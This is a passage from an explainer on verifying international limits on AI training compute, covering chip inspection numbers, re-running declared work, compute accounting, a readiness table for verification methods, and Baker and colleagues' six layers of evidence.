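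Shavit also calculated that, with ten million H100s in the world, inspectors would have to examine roughly 6,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have to examine 77,000. With 20.2 million chips in the world, both numbers double, which would require about 12 inspectors for the larger run and 155 for the smaller at Shavit's assumed rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the calculation depends on chips that record what they were doing, and Shavit notes that many of those already sold lack the necessary security features.

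A newer protocol, *OVIG* (2026), uses a similar check for a commercial purpose. A customer hires a provider to train a model, a committee re-runs randomly chosen parts of the work, and the provider is paid only if every re-run part passes. The customer has to publish the starting model, the data and the training procedure in advance. Leading AI developers would not accept this requirement, because these are among their most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that verifiers re-run the work in a data centre that both sides trust and that would release only the result.

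Repeating a declared run tests its correctness but cannot reveal a run that the developer left out. To address this, Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator adds up all the work the verifier has confirmed and shows that its chips did not have enough time left for a prohibited run. The declared total can be lower than the work the chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A developer could honestly declare 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a site declared 10²⁷ FLOP in total and the verifier had to allow for the same proportion of excess, the allowance alone would be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

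### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to develop, assuming strong political support.

| Method | What it helps to establish | Estimated time from late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips at declared sites | Completeness | Possible at once |
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Completeness | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Completeness, for large sites | Under 1 year |
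| Chips that report their location | Completeness | 2 to 4 years |
| Compute accounting | Completeness, at known sites | Under 1 year |
| Comparison with recorded power draw | Correctness | Under 2 years |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Correctness | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure monitoring processor beside each AI chip | Both | 2 to 5 years |

Some of these estimates look optimistic two years later. By November 2026, the comparison with recorded power draw had only just been tested on one chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated that compute accounting could be ready in less than a year, but they rated its feasibility as only medium. It also depends on other methods to confirm the work it adds up.

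Baker and colleagues group the possibilities into six largely independent layers, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them:

- security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips did;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, combined with re-running of declared work;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
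- interviews with staff;
- intelligence gathering by governments.

The three technical layers would give the most detailed evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around them until researchers solve many problems. Some chips would need replacing, and each side would have to trust equipment that the other might have tampered with. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

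Scher and Thiergart observe that inspectors who could read a developer's code would not need most of these devices. Secrecy makes such access difficult, but Baker and colleagues hope that security features in newer chips will let a verifier run agreed tests on a model without seeing it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues think a skilled attacker could probably still break the current versions of these security features.
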